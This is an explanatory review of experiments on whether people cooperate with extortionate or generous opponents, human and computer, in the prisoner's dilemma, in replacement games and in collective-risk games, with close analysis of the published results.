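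The strong extortionate and strong generous programs are equally complex by one measure, since each has two responses that are certain and two that depend on chance. But the extortioner is certain to defect after a student defects, whereas the generous program is certain to cooperate after a student cooperates. Students can therefore quickly learn what defecting leads to with the extortioner, and what cooperating leads to with the generous program.

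Most students started by defecting. Against the strong extortioner, a student who keeps defecting earns 10 cents every round and sees no sign that higher earnings are possible. The only way to find out is to cooperate, which earns nothing in that round. The student therefore gives up 10 cents for a test that has a 46% chance of producing no visible response. Even a student who cooperates three times in a row has about a one-in-five chance of earning nothing in all three rounds.

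The strong generous program, by contrast, restarts cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.364, so even a student who never cooperates sees it cooperate in about 31% of rounds. If the student cooperates once, the program is certain to cooperate in the next round, and a student who keeps cooperating earns 30 cents in every round after that. Students can notice this well before sixty rounds have passed.

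Some features of the generous program do not make cooperation easier to learn. Its fresh starts also reward defectors with 50 cents each time, and a permanent defector earns an average of 22.3 cents a round, which may seem good enough. A student who switches from mutual defection to cooperation can also expect to gain more over five rounds with the extortioner (about 23 cents) than with the generous program (about 17 cents). But the benefit of cooperating is steady and easy to see with the generous program, whereas with the extortioner it comes after a guaranteed loss, in a mix of rounds that pay 30 cents and rounds that pay nothing.

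So although the programs were equally rewarding, some were harder to learn than others, which weakens the argument against slow learning. More rounds would not necessarily help, because someone who settles into defecting against an extortioner sees the same result every time and would know no more after 500 rounds than after ten.

Choosing a different extortioner can't remove this difficulty. When both players defect, neither has any surplus, and the straight-line relation then requires the extortioner never to cooperate. If it sometimes did, a partner who kept defecting would get ahead, and it would no longer be an extortioner. Using a milder extortioner doesn't separate the explanations either, because it is both fairer and easier to learn. After a person's first cooperative move, the mild extortioner cooperates in return 79% of the time, compared with 54% for the strong one.

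### People facing a computer that can refuse

People appear to cooperate with exploiters in one recent study, *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness and may drive* (Pulcu, 2024). The study reports that people cooperated more than their "individualistic" opponents did and still could not escape extortion, "risking 'extinction' in 70% of the cases".

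Pulcu reanalysed an earlier experiment that used an ultimatum game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Fifty people made offers to two computer programs, with 120 trials per program. On each trial, the participant chose one of two divisions of money, and the program accepted or rejected it. The program's response depended partly on chance and partly on a formula that combined its own share, the participant's share and the difference between them. The "prosocial" program's formula penalised unequal divisions more heavily than the individualistic one's. Participants had first watched 180 trials to learn what each program tended to accept.

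Pulcu then treated these choices as moves in a dilemma. A participant "cooperated" by choosing the offer that the program seemed more likely to accept, and the program "cooperated" by accepting it. The individualistic program extorted participants in the sense that it took more money from the accepted offers than they did. Pulcu also checked all 100 pairings for a true zero-determinant strategy and found none.

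Extinction here refers to Pulcu's projection of what the person and the program in each pair would earn if both kept their observed habits forever, counting rejected offers as losses. The individualistic program was projected to earn more than the person in 70% of pairs, compared with 14% for the prosocial program. The difference in average projected earnings between people and programs was not statistically significant for either program.

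In this game, people made the offers, with instructions to earn as much as they could, and the computer could refuse them. According to Pulcu, choosing the offer more likely to be accepted earned more money on average. The study is evidence that people will adapt to a demanding responder when doing so earns them more, but it doesn't explain why people in the responder's position withhold cooperation from an extortioner.

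### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Spanknebel and Pawelzik proposed testing their model by having 500 people play 200 rounds each against a program, which would take about 50 minutes per person. In simulations, that was enough data to roughly recover how players' probabilities of cooperating change as they play. Such an experiment could show whether the learning rule is right. But the strong extortioner would still be both unfair and hard to learn, so two changes to the 2014 design would be more informative about why people hold back.

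The first is to pay the person a fixed extra 18.2 cents in every round and make clear that the other player doesn't receive it. The extortioner's moves and the reward for cooperating stay the same. But a person who always cooperates now earns as much as the extortioner, and one who always defects earns 18.2 cents a round more. People may mind being ahead less than being behind, so a concern for equality might not push them strongly toward cooperation, but it would no longer be a reason to refuse.

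The second change is to show people, before the game, how much they would earn on average against an extortionate opponent by always cooperating, alternating or always defecting. This removes the need to learn this by playing but leaves the outcome as unequal as before.

| If people hold back because of | Extra 18.2 cents a round | Information about what each way of playing earns |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of unequal outcomes | Cooperation rises | Little change |
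| Conditional cooperation | Little change | Little change |
| Slow learning | Little change | Cooperation rises |

Participants in every group would have to be unaware that they were playing a program, since people may care less about a gap between themselves and a machine. If neither change made much difference, conditional cooperation would be the most likely explanation, and the comparison based on the program's coin tosses could test it directly. If both changes raised cooperation, each explanation would be partly right. This result seems the most likely, since the students' cooperation closely followed their opponents' moves but grew only with the opponent that was both fair and easy to understand.

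## What changes when people know they face a machine and play for longer

The students in the 2014 experiment played only sixty rounds, and they had good reason to think their opponent was another student. Either fact might explain why they cooperated so little with the extortioners. Sixty rounds may be too few to work out how a partly random opponent plays, and people may refuse terms from a person that they would accept from a machine.

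In an experiment with 256 students at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, Wang and colleagues varied whether students knew they faced a computer program and how long they played. Extortion earned more than generosity only when students both knew this and played 500 rounds.

### Eight groups of 32 students

Each group played one of the two strong programs from 2014, with the same payoffs and the same probabilities of cooperating. Four groups faced the extortioner and four faced the generous program. Against each program, two groups played 60 rounds and two played 500. In each pair, the experimenters told one group that they would play "a fixed computer program" and the other only that they would play "a fixed opponent".

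Students sat alone in small rooms and had pen and paper to record every choice and score. Unlike the 2014 students, they knew roughly how long the game would last. After the 60th or 500th round, each round had a 10% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to defect in a known final round.

| Game | Program that earned more | Students' cooperation with the extortioner | Students' cooperation with the generous program |
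|---|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds, undisclosed | Generous (p = 0.019) | No clear trend | Rose |
| 60 rounds, disclosed | No significant difference | No clear trend | Rose |
| 500 rounds, undisclosed | Generous (p < 0.001) | Fell slightly | Rose |
| 500 rounds, disclosed | Extortioner (p < 0.001) | Rose | Rose |

The short undisclosed games repeated the 2014 result. In the long undisclosed games the generous program's advantage was even larger, so longer play alone did not help the extortioner. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.125 between the round number and the share of students cooperating with the extortioner (p = 0.005). A steady fall would score −1, so cooperation drifted down but did not collapse. Cooperation clearly did not rise, but the p-value makes the decline look more certain than it is, because it treats the 500 rounds as separate observations although the same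 32 people produced all of them.

In the short disclosed games the two programs earned about the same, but students still cooperated significantly more with the generous one.

In the long games where people knew they faced a machine, the extortioner averaged 2.943 points a round, 30% more than the generous program's 2.263. Half of the extortioners averaged more than 3, the payoff for steady mutual cooperation. Over the last 60 rounds their average rose to 3.127, significantly above 3 (p = 0.021). They were then getting 78% of the surplus that full cooperation would have given them, compared with about a third for the strong extortioner in 2014.

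The reversal in the long games is very unlikely to be due to chance, since each program won one version by a wide margin. The effect of disclosure in the short games is much less certain. The generous program's lead was modest when people weren't told they faced a program, and the lack of a significant difference when they were told doesn't prove that disclosure reduced that lead.

An earlier preprint from the same team, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), reported only the two long disclosed groups, which played on 19 and 21 November 2014. Their results are identical to those in the 2016 paper, so the team apparently added the other six groups later. If so, students were not randomly assigned to be told that they faced a program, and the disclosed and undisclosed groups may have differed in other ways.

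### Why equal cooperation favours the extortioner

The extortioner won because it earns more from the same amount of cooperation. In the long games where students knew they faced a machine, they cooperated with the extortioner in 68.4% of rounds and with the generous program in 64.5%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59).

The next table shows this for a partner who cooperates with a fixed probability. The figures are calculated from the programs' known probabilities.

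| Partner's chance of cooperating | Extortioner earns | Generous program earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 1.98 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2.56 | 2.06 |
| 70% | 3.08 | 2.50 |
| 100% | 3.73 | 3.00 |

The extortioner earns more in every row. The generous program can earn more only if its partners cooperate considerably more often than the extortioner's do. If an extortioner's partners cooperate 30% of the time, the generous program's partners must cooperate about 47% of the time for the two programs to earn the same. In 2014 the generous program's partners cooperated 70% of the time, so it earned comfortably more. A moderate gap in cooperation can leave the two programs with similar scores, as happened in the short games where people were told they faced a machine.

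The payoff lines also give the students' earnings in the long disclosed games. Again this is arithmetic:

against the extortioner: 1 + (2.943 − 1)/3 ≈ 1.65

against the generous program: 3 − (3 − 2.263)/3 ≈ 2.75

The measured averages in the preprint were 1.703 and 2.746. The second matches the expected value almost exactly. The first is slightly high because the extortioner cooperated in 43.6% of rounds, while its stated probabilities imply about 42.3%. That gap is larger than chance would normally produce over 16,000 rounds, but too small to affect the comparison.

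Students who faced the extortionate program cooperated about as often as those who faced the generous one, but earned over a point a round less. Extortion "outperformed" generosity only in the program's own earnings. Student and program together earned 4.65 points a round under extortion, against 5.01 under generosity.

Most of the change in earnings since 2014 was also in the extortioner's results. In 2014, the strong extortioner earned the equivalent of 1.92 points a round and the strong generous program 2.37. In the longer games where people knew they faced a machine, the extortioner earned a full point more and the generous program about a tenth of a point less. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different students in different countries, but it suggests that the main question is why people came to cooperate with the extortioner.

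### What the students had to learn

Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56.3% in the first hundred rounds to 75.7% in the last hundred. According to Xu and colleagues, the rise lasted about half of the 500 rounds.

Defecting earns a student more points in the current round than cooperating, whatever happened in the previous round. After mutual cooperation with the extortioner, for instance, a student can expect 3.77 points from defecting and 2.08 from cooperating. A student who considers only the current round will therefore conclude that defecting is better.

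The reward for cooperating comes a round later. Against the extortioner, a student's expected payoff in the next round is between 1.61 and 3.77 points after cooperating, depending on what each side does, and at most 1 after defecting. With the generous program, it is at least 3.00 after cooperating and at most 2.46 after defecting. To discover this pattern, a student must sort the rounds by his or her own previous move. Someone with a written record could do that, but it takes a fair number of rounds because the extortioner's responses to cooperation are random.

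It also takes a willingness to cooperate after being exploited, which the students in the long disclosed games showed surprisingly often. They cooperated 78.5% of the time after the extortioner had cooperated and 60.8% of the time after it had defected. In 2014, people facing the same program cooperated only 19.1% of the time after it defected, though they responded to its cooperation much as the Chinese students did. Some of this contrast may reflect the mix of people in each group. But within Wang and colleagues' own experiment, students were also more likely to cooperate after a defection if they knew they were facing a program.

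This suggests why extortion succeeded only when students knew they faced a program and had enough time. Wang and colleagues suspect that conditional cooperation kept students who weren't told from finding the profitable way to play, even in 500 rounds. Students who were told kept cooperating often enough to see the benefit, but sixty rounds were too few for them to act on it. This account fits the results from all four versions of the game, though the experiment did not test it directly.

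Neither fairness nor slow learning alone explains these results. If people had lacked only experience, cooperation should have risen in the long games in which they weren't told they faced a machine. If they had objected only to unfair treatment by another person, students who knew they faced a machine in the short games should have cooperated as readily with the extortionate program as with the generous one.

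Besides giving students more experience, a longer game may have encouraged them to experiment, because they knew its length in advance and had more to gain. Someone who switches from always defecting to always cooperating with the extortioner gains about 54 points over 60 rounds and about 450 over 500, while an unsuccessful attempt loses one point in either game. Wang and colleagues found that behaviour in the long and short games already differed during the first sixty rounds, when everyone had had the same amount of practice. They mention learning as a possible reason, but the students' expectations seem a likelier explanation for a difference that early.

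Some students did not become more cooperative even after hundreds of rounds against an opponent they had been told was a machine. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether these students had failed to see the benefit of cooperating or were refusing on purpose.

### The meaning of "a fixed computer program"

Students in the disclosed groups learned from the words "computer program" in their instructions that the opponent was a machine. They could also gather from the word "fixed" that its way of playing would not change.

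The second piece could remove a reason to refuse even if people's feelings about machines do not change. Someone who refuses only in order to get better terms, like Press and Dyson's thinking partner, should give in to any opponent that cannot change, whether machine or person.

The undisclosed groups also saw the word "fixed", but "a fixed opponent" most naturally means the same opponent throughout. Few students would have taken it to mean a person who had committed to a rule. The wording therefore doesn't give the two sets of groups the same beliefs about the opponent's ability to respond.

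People who know they are playing a program may also assume that nobody receives its points. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, an experiment that varied who received a machine's earnings, found that concern for fairness and reciprocity mostly disappeared when the money went to nobody or only to the machine. In those cases, few people were willing to give up their own money to help the other player or to destroy its payoff. If nobody receives an extortionate program's points, people have little reason to punish it.

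These explanations lead to different predictions outside the laboratory. If students gave in because the opponent was a machine, people should give in to any opponent they know is a machine, as long as cooperating is profitable for them. If students gave in because the machine's strategy was fixed, people should start refusing again when they believe a machine can adapt. If students gave in because no person received the machine's earnings, people should refuse a program that makes money for a company or another person.

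Wang and colleagues leave open whether playing against a computer is the same as playing against a person with a fixed strategy, and whether people would find the best reply sooner if they knew the strategy was fixed. Two additional groups would do much to answer these questions. Participants in one group would be told that they were playing against a program that might change its play. Those in the other would believe that a fellow student had committed in advance to a written rule and would be paid for the result.

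### Does the machine label alone make people cooperate?

In other experiments that changed only what people believed about their partner, people generally cooperated less when they thought it was a machine. This makes it harder to attribute the extortioner's success to telling people they were playing a computer.

The clearest test is *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019) by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in which 698 people played at least fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half played another person and half played S++, a learning program that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told about half of each group truthfully whether their partner was a person or a program, and misled the rest.

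People cooperated 46% of the time with the program and 41% of the time with other people. But their beliefs about the partner mattered more than whether it was really a program. Those who believed they faced a program cooperated about ten percentage points less. This difference was not clear in the first round, but it was present by the second, whether the partner had just cooperated or defected, and it lasted through the fiftieth.

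Among participants who knew they were playing a program, the researchers also told 190 that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These participants behaved much like those who did not get this advice. The advice was vague, and a table of what each way of playing earns might have worked better. Still, the result is some evidence that telling people they will do better by cooperating is not enough to make them cooperate with a machine.

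S++ adapted to its partner and was not an extortioner, and participants had no assurance that its strategy was fixed. Disclosure lowered cooperation with this program, which played decently. Disclosure must have worked differently with the extortioner, either because the students knew its strategy was fixed or because people react differently to a machine that treats them badly.

### Less guilt towards machines, and less retaliation

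In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) investigated why people cooperate less with machines. Their nine experiments used games that each pair played only once, so the results cannot show how people learn, but they do separate distrust from selfishness as explanations. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI agent, even though participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person.

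The difference was larger in a trust game, where the second player knows that the first has already cooperated and can either share the proceeds or take them all. In this game, 75% of second players shared with a person, but only 34% shared with an AI. In another game, people who took advantage of a partner's kindness reported less guilt if the partner was an AI.

Karpus and colleagues also asked whether people want to beat machines. They used a stag hunt, in which a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than by cooperating. Participants cooperated almost as often with an AI (80%) as with a person (86%), and the difference was not significant. An extortioner's partner faces a related choice, because defecting narrows the gap between their earnings but lowers the partner's own. The stag hunt results give no sign that people are more willing to give up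 money to improve their relative position when the other player is a machine.

If people feel freer to exploit a generous machine, a generous program should earn less when players know what it is. The long disclosed games provide slight evidence of this. After the generous program cooperated, students cooperated in return 66.5% of the time, whereas in 2014 people did so about four times in five, whichever program they faced. This would also help explain why the generous program earned slightly less over 500 disclosed rounds than over 60 undisclosed rounds in Germany.

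People may also be slower to retaliate against an uncooperative machine. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) tested this in two studies with 4,171 American adults. Each participant played ten rounds with a simple program, which the researchers described either as a bot or as another participant. The program always cooperated, always defected, played at random or played tit for tat.

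People generally cooperated less with a partner they believed was a bot, and the gap grew over time when that partner always cooperated. When the partner always defected, the gap reversed. In the first study, people cooperated with the defecting "bot" as much as with the defecting "human" by the third round, and more by the seventh. A similar shift occurred in the second study.

Harrell and Traeger had not expected this. They suggest that participants were trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or that people tolerate behaviour from a bot that they would not accept from a person. Either reaction would benefit an extortioner. Cooperating with a partner that always defects wastes money, but an extortioner responds to cooperation, and a person who keeps trying will eventually notice. Ten rounds with such a crude program are very different from 500 with an extortioner, but this is the closest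 outside evidence for what happened in Hangzhou. It suggests that people repay kindness and punish unkindness less when they play with machines.

This may not hold everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Unlike the Americans in the earlier study, the participants in Japan cooperated as much with AI agents as with people, and they felt much the same about exploiting either. The students in the 2014 experiment were in Germany and those in the long games with disclosure were in China, so some of the apparent effect of disclosure or length could be a difference between countries.

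### Partners that can talk

The machines in most of these studies could only cooperate or defect. Newer experiments use large language models, which can also discuss the game, and the results are more mixed.

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner. They exchanged messages before every choice and knew whether the partner was a machine. They cooperated with agents designed to act fairly about as much as with other people. They cooperated less with agents that always cooperated, which fits the evidence on exploitation, and also less with selfish agents. So people do cooperate less with a machine that treats them badly, at least when they will not meet it again and can gain nothing by putting up with it.

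Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied longer relationships by having 234 people play seven repeated games, each against a new partner and with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Most participants knowingly faced OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Without conversation, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds, and about 40% of them were best described as always defecting, although the model almost always opened by cooperating. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, so experience helped here as well.

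Conversation raised participants' cooperation much more, to 84% with a single chat before each game and 85% with a chat before every round. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who chatted with the model, but this difference was of borderline significance and was no longer clear in the last three games. The study had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether 49% is lower than the rate such pairs would have reached.

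How people cooperated is more relevant to extortion. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best described the participants who could chat before every round. Tit for tat was the closest match for 40% of those with a human partner and none of those with the AI. Unconditional cooperation was the closest match for 15% of those with a human partner and 40% of those with the AI. The comparison is flawed because the AI groups had longer to chat and most of them played at a different university. Defections were also so rare that the estimates cannot clearly distinguish people who would always cooperate from those who would have retaliated against a defection. Participants who threatened to punish a defection followed through only about half the time.

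An extortioner earns most from a partner who cooperates unconditionally. But GPT-5.2 seldom defected first, so these participants rarely had a defection to forgive. The experiment therefore does not show how long they would have continued to cooperate with a friendly-sounding partner that kept taking the larger share.

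## When refusing costs more: replaceable partners and collective risk

In the 2014 experiment, refusing to cooperate with the strong extortioner cost a student only about 9 cents a round. Two experiments published in 2016 made refusing far more expensive, and students played the extortioners as well as their partners. Extortion did much better under these conditions, but what the researchers called extortion was also less like the strategy Press and Dyson had described.

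### The power to replace a partner

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one player in each group more power than the others. The 167 participants, first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg, played sixty rounds for the same payoffs as in 2014. In every round, a "double player" played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two "single players" and could treat them differently, while the single players did not play each other. Participants saw everyone's choices after each round but did not know how long the game would last.

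Seventeen groups played this way throughout. In another 29 groups, a third single player sat out and earned nothing. After every ten rounds, the double player could bring that person in and drop one of the two active partners, who then earned nothing for at least the next ten rounds. A later review, *Extortion* (Milinski, 2021), compares the double player to an employer who can dismiss an employee and hire a replacement.

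This option changes what refusal costs each side. It lowers the minimum a single player can guarantee by defecting from 10 cents a round to zero, and the double player has to put up with an uncooperative partner for only ten rounds. In theory, the double player could now defect in almost every round while both partners went on cooperating, because they would otherwise earn nothing. An equal split is also a possible equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which will happen.

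Double players did use the option to replace uncooperative partners. They replaced 51.3% of those who had cooperated in five or fewer of the ten rounds, compared with 17.4% of those who had cooperated more often. They also compared their two partners, replacing the less cooperative one 60.9% of the time and the more cooperative one 20.6% of the time. Even when both partners had cooperated in most rounds, the less cooperative one was replaced 41.7% of the time.

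Single players' cooperation rose from 43.5% in the first twenty rounds to 64.4% in the last twenty. Some of this increase could come from double players replacing defectors with cooperators, but individuals also became more cooperative. Single players cooperated in 43.6% of their first ten active rounds and 56.9% of their last ten (p = 0.007).

Most of the gain went to the double players, who earned 24.3 cents per interaction with the replacement option and 20.7 without it (p = 0.015). Active single players cooperated in 55% of rounds with the option and 42% without it. However, they earned 19.4 cents with it and 18.8 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

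### Who counted as an extortioner

Hilbe and colleagues called a double player an extortioner if the player's cooperation rate was at least 10% lower than that of the single players, and the most cooperative single player in the group earned more than the least cooperative one. A double player who simply defected might meet the first condition, and one who played tit for tat might meet the second, but neither should meet both.

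| Double players who | Without replacement (17) | With replacement (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at least 10% less than their partners | 3 | 15 |
| Had a most cooperative partner who earned more than the least cooperative one | 13 | 22 |
| Met both conditions | 1 | 13 |

The difference between 1 of 17 and 13 of 29 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). It comes entirely from the cooperation test, since about three quarters of the double players passed the earnings test in both versions of the game. The power to replace partners made double players more likely to cooperate less than their partners, but no more likely to reward cooperation.

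By this count, 16 of the 29 double players did not extort, and Hilbe and colleagues conclude that a slight majority refused to take unilateral advantage of their partners. This slightly overstates the result, because two of the 16 cooperated at least 10% less than their partners and escaped the label only because cooperation wasn't profitable in their groups. Including those two, 15 of the 29 took advantage of their partners in the ordinary sense. Most of those who treated their partners evenly probably did so by choice, since the vast majority of double players said in questionnaires after the game that they knew they held the stronger position.

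### What extortion earned, and what resisting cost

The next table compares the groups that had an extortioner with the other groups in which the double player could replace partners. Earnings are in cents per interaction.

| | Groups with an extortioner (13) | Other groups (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Double player's cooperation rate | 37.1% | 51.9% |
| Single players' cooperation rate | 59.2% | 51.9% |
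| Double player earned | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Single players earned | 16.1 | 22.1 |

Both differences in earnings are statistically significant, but the difference in the single players' cooperation is not (p = 0.329). The two sides together earned 43.2 cents in groups with an extortioner and 44.2 cents in groups without one, so extortion mostly moved money from one side to the other.

According to Hilbe and colleagues, 56.5% of the extortioners' money came from rounds in which they defected and the partner cooperated. Combined with the cooperation rates, this implies that in an average interaction the extortioner exploited the partner in about 31% of rounds, both cooperated in 29%, both defected in 32%, and the partner exploited the extortioner in the remaining 8%.

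An average of 27.1 cents is far above the 19.2 cents that the strong extortioner earned from people in 2014, but below the 30 cents that steady mutual cooperation pays. Some double players passed 30 cents, and the most successful averaged 34.3.

The 5-cent advantage over other double players probably overstates what a person could gain by trying to extort. If a double player tried it and the partners responded by defecting, both sides would have cooperated rarely and at similar rates. The double player would then have failed the cooperation test and counted as a non-extortioner with low earnings. The comparison between games with and without the replacement option doesn't have this problem, and the double players' advantage in that comparison was 3.6 cents.

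Few single players tried to oppose an extortioner, and those who did were usually soon replaced. The questionnaires suggest that many of the replaced players regretted their early choices. In groups with an extortioner, the least cooperative single player was active for only 30 rounds on average and earned €4.59. An average single player in these groups was active for 40 rounds and would have earned about €6.44.

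In groups without an extortioner, the least cooperative single player did much better, with 35.3 active rounds and €7.53. Fewer active rounds explain less than half of that €2.94 gap. The rest came from lower pay per active round in groups with an extortioner, roughly 15 cents instead of 21. Not all of these players were resisting on purpose. Some may just have been slow to see what the double player wanted.

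### Were the double players using a zero-determinant strategy?

The human extortioners cooperated 20.5% of the time after a partner defected, which a strict extortioner never does. After a partner cooperated, they cooperated 42.9% of the time, less often than the strong program did.

If a double player always responded at these two rates, a partner who cooperated in every round would earn an average of 0.429 × 30, or about 12.9 cents, per round. A partner who defected in every round would earn 0.205 × 50 + 0.795 × 10, or about 18.2 cents. So if the double player couldn't replace anyone, the partner would do better by defecting, unlike the partner of a true extortioner.

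The risk of being replaced supplied the missing incentive to cooperate. At those rates, a player who defected for a whole ten-round block would earn about 53 cents more than one who cooperated. But across all the groups, partners who cooperated in half the rounds or less were 34 percentage points more likely to lose their place. Missing one block cost about €1.61 at the average pay under an extortioner, so the added risk cost about 54 cents, or more if the player stayed out longer. This rough estimate probably understates the risk for someone who never cooperated.

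Hilbe and colleagues present some evidence on the other side. Across ten-round blocks in groups with an extortioner, single players who cooperated more also earned more, and the extortioner's earnings rose even faster, as the theory predicts. But a double player who happens to be more cooperative in some block raises the partner's earnings and probably the partner's cooperation too, so the correlation doesn't show that single players earned more because they cooperated. The two reaction rates also have a weakness, because they average over thirteen people, some of whom may have played much more like the programs.

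The extortioners also cooperated less late in a block, in 30.4% of the last five rounds compared with 43.8% of the first five (p = 0.009), while their partners showed no such drop. A memory-one strategy responds only to the previous round, so it can't take into account how far a block has progressed. Perhaps the double players took most when retaliation was riskiest for their partners, just before the decision about whom to replace.

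On average, the extortioners' gain over the mutual-defection payoff was 2.8 times as large as their partners' gain, close to the ratio of 3 that the strong program enforces. But many strategies can produce the same average. A zero-determinant strategy enforces its ratio whatever the partner does, whereas the double players came close to it with partners who were afraid of being dropped.

### Extortion that the partner can see

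In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), one side also had the stronger position but could not replace the other player. The game was a simultaneous version of a trust game in which only the second player could earn more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. The simplest way to do this was to cooperate at random in some rounds but not all. As long as the second player cooperated in more than a quarter of rounds, the first player still earned more by cooperating. Participants met a new partner in every round.

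When first players could see how often their current partner had cooperated in the past, 10 of 29 second players averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. The number was 17 of 29 when participants submitted strategies in advance for a computer to play. When first players could see only the partner's latest move, none of the 27 second players did so, although many still tried and cooperation fell.

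A first player who sees only the latest move can't distinguish a partner who cooperates three times in four from one who has stopped cooperating. A first player who sees the whole record can tell how often the partner cooperates and can accept that rate. The single players in the replacement experiment could keep such a record, since they saw every choice in the group and had paper for notes. But the average extortioner in that experiment earned 27.1 cents, which is less than mutual cooperation pays, and so did not succeed by the standard of D'Arcangelo and colleagues.

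### A target that everyone needs

In the collective-risk dilemma, a game modelled on climate negotiations, players cannot dismiss one another. They contribute to a common account, and if the total falls short of a target, everyone will probably lose whatever they kept. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues ran this game with 630 students from five German universities for *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016).

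Each student had €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. The target was half of all the money in the group. If the group missed it, the students lost everything they had left with 90% probability. Every group played three such games, with fresh money each time. There were fifteen groups of each kind:

| Treatment | Who decided | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Six players | Each player for himself or herself | €120 |
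| Eighteen players | Each player for himself or herself | €360 |
| Six representatives | One member of each three-person "country", for all three | €360 |

A representative played with the country's combined €120, and the three members shared what was left. The computer picked the representatives for the first game. Before each later game, the members voted to keep their representative or choose another, and in all but the first four groups they first wrote pledges about how they would play.

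Milinski and colleagues called players "selfish" if they gave less than €20 of their own €40, or less than €60 as a representative, and "fair" otherwise. Selfish players were more common among the representatives than in the six-player groups (p = 0.01). The role itself was part of the reason, since randomly chosen representatives already gave less than six people deciding for themselves in the first game, before any election (p = 0.019).

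Voting added to this, though less clearly than the Max Planck Society's headline, *Voters prefer to be represented by extortioners* (2016), implies. After the first game, the representatives who kept their posts had given less than those who lost them (p = 0.01), but after the second game this was only a tendency. Selfish pledges were more common among the winners than among all members, but the difference was significant only after the second game. Voters whose own pledges were selfish gave 71.3% of their votes to selfish candidates, while those with fair pledges gave 78.9% of theirs to fair ones.

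*Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game* (İriş, Lee and Tavoni, 2019), an independent experiment, also found that representatives contribute less under pressure from the people they represent. Teams of three elected a delegate only once, so nobody had to worry about re-election. When teammates could send suggestions, delegates gave less than people who decided for themselves, and they leaned towards the lower of the two suggestions. But voters don't always want a selfish representative. İriş and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon in which groups of nine elected one member to set everyone's contributions. In that game, which had no other team to shift the burden to, most groups chose a high contributor.

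### Why the fair players paid

The selfish players counted as extortioners only if they earned more than the others by giving less, got the others to make up the shortfall, and did so consistently from game to game. They earned more in every game, and 34 of the 42 selfish representatives whom voters re-elected were selfish again in the next game. Fair players gave more over the three games (p = 0.0057), but selfish players' contributions did not increase significantly.

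The table gives the number of groups, out of fifteen, in which the fair players made up the whole shortfall.

| Treatment | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Eighteen players | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 4 | 9 | 10 |

That makes 73 of 135 games. But the target equals the sum of the fair shares, so making up the shortfall is the same as reaching the target. Any group that succeeds with a below-average contributor therefore passes this part of the test, whatever that contributor intended.

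The fair players had a strong financial reason to make up the shortfall. In one six-player group, three selfish players gave €44 between them instead of €60. The other three covered the missing €16, giving about €25.33 each and keeping €14.67. If they had stopped at €20 each, the group would have collected €104 and missed the target. Each would then have held €20 with a 90% chance of losing it, which is worth €2 on average. By paying €5.33 more than the fair share, each was €12.67 better off on average.

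The argument holds even for large contributions. A player who gives nothing in a group that misses the target expects to keep €4, so giving as much as €36 to reach it would leave that player no worse off. In the Max Planck Society's statement, Milinski describes the fair players' choice as "little or nothing".

The selfish players in that group had the same financial incentive to make up the shortfall, and more to lose, since they kept about €25.33 each. If the fair players had refused to make it up, the selfish ones would have gained by doing so themselves. Each side wanted the other to pay, and the selfish players got their way because they seemed less likely to give in. The fair players could learn this over three games with the same people.

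Milinski and colleagues suggest that students tolerated extortion here because much more was at stake than in the prisoner's dilemma. İriş and colleagues' experiment offers some support, since contributions rose with the probability of loss. But stakes can't be the whole explanation, because members of the eighteen-player groups also had €40 each and faced the same 90% risk, yet Milinski and colleagues found no significant compensation there. One person's extra €4 matters less in a group that size, and it is easier to wait for someone else to pay. The treatments' success rates in the third game did not differ significantly, so this contrast is suggestive at best.

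### Extortion without an extortionate strategy

Milinski and colleagues extended the theory of zero-determinant strategies to this game. In their version, an extortionate player gives nothing in the first round and then a fixed fraction, *s*, of what the others gave on average in the round before. Over a long game,

extortioner's total contribution ≈ *s* × the others' average total contribution

With *s* = 1/2 in a six-player group, the other five do best together by giving €21.82 each, while the extortioner gives €10.91. The five keep €18.18 each and the extortioner keeps €29.09. Milinski and colleagues proved that such strategies exist but did not check whether any student used one. They looked for the three broader signs instead.

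The selfish representatives' behaviour fits the strict definition of extortion only in part. They gave more towards the end of a game than at the beginning, as someone copying a fraction of the others' contributions would. But such a person should also give more from game to game as the others do, and the selfish representatives' contributions did not clearly rise across games. Many may instead have settled on a low total and kept to it.

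In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner has to create the partner's incentive to cooperate by responding differently to cooperation and defection. In the collective-risk dilemma, the group's contribution target creates the incentive, which benefits anyone who gives too little, whatever their motive.

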